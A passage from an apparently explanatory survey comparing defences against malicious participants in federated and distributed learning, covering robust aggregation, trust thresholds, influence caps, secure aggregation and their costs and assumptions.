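The next table compares the main defences. The waiting time is the number of rounds agents spend collecting evidence before they rely on it.

| Defence | Extra data | Extra hardware | Extra computation | Waiting time | Who sees individual updates | Assumption that breaks it |
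|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean at a server | None | None | Sorting values | None | Server | Malicious nodes are a minority |
| FLTrust | About 100 examples | None | One extra training run per round | None | Server | Root data are clean and representative |
| FL-OA | Hundreds of examples, held by the auditor | Auditor's server | One extra training run, an audit and more work on devices | None, but longer rounds | Server and auditor | Auditor is honest and its data resemble the devices' |
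| FoggyTrust | About 100 examples per group | One fog node per group | One extra training run per group | None | Client's fog node | Every fog node is honest and groups are internally similar |
| Fixed trust threshold (Yemini and colleagues) | None | Antennas, cameras or similar | Very little | None required, up to about 100 rounds useful in most simulations | Neighbours | Each attacker's observations average below 0.5 |
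| Comparison with the most trusted neighbour (Aydın and colleagues; Akgün and colleagues) | None | Antennas, cameras or similar | Very little | 60 and 25 rounds in simulations | Neighbours | Honest observations have equal averages, and attacks lower them often enough |

Zhang and colleagues found that a round of FL-OA with 30 devices took 7.54 minutes, compared with 4.07 for plain averaging and 4.09 for FLTrust. Most of the difference came from sending updates between the server and the auditor. Each update was 41.8 megabytes, so 30 of them came to about 1.25 gigabytes, which takes over three minutes at 50 megabits per second.

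Physical measurements can reveal a device's location, a privacy risk that the table leaves out. This risk matters little for a team of robots with one owner but a great deal for people carrying phones.

An operator can reduce the exposure of updates with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the combined result. The server then normally can't check individual updates. *RFLPA* makes secure aggregation compatible with cosine scores like FLTrust's, and the same framework could run Krum. The median and trimmed mean are harder to protect, because existing secure methods for ranking values need on the order of log M rounds of communication, where M is the range of possible values, or around 32 rounds for about four billion values. Root-data checks are therefore easier to combine with secure aggregation than some of the simplest message-based rules.

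### Combining defences

Agents that learn whom to trust are most vulnerable at the start, so it makes sense to limit everyone's influence until the evidence has accumulated. Aydın and colleagues and Akgün and colleagues do this with a cap. An agent gives each trusted neighbour a weight of

1 / max(number of trusted neighbours + 1, cap)

and keeps the rest for itself. Suppose an agent with the value 0 trusts three neighbours, and one is an undetected attacker that sends 4. Without a cap, each neighbour has a weight of 1/4, and the attacker moves the agent by 1 in a single round. With a cap of 10, it moves the agent by 0.4. Honest neighbours lose influence too, which slows agreement, and the cap has no effect once an agent trusts nine or more neighbours.

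Both studies limited influence in their simulations with a cap of 10, alongside accumulated trust and a waiting period. They did not vary the cap, so its separate contribution is unknown. In the theory, doubling the cap halves the bound on the attackers' direct influence but does not halve the larger term, which covers honest agents' mistakes about one another.

FJ-DGD, the method of Ballotta and colleagues, could provide a similar safeguard for training models. It uses a fixed level of stubbornness and no trust observations, but it might be adapted so that an agent starts out stubborn and collaborates more as its trust observations accumulate.

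Other combinations have only partial support. FL-OA combines a median across devices with an outside root dataset, and its tests include malicious majorities. Rassou and Gonzalez tested three ways to combine the results of fog nodes, but none was designed to withstand a malicious fog node. A median across fog nodes could withstand one, but it might ignore a region whose data differ from the rest.

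A robot team could use radio fingerprints to remove false identities, then trim the remaining members' values to limit the influence of a hijacked robot whose signal is genuine. The quadrotor experiment supports the radio check and the W-MSR theorems support the trimming, but neither covers the two together in distributed learning.
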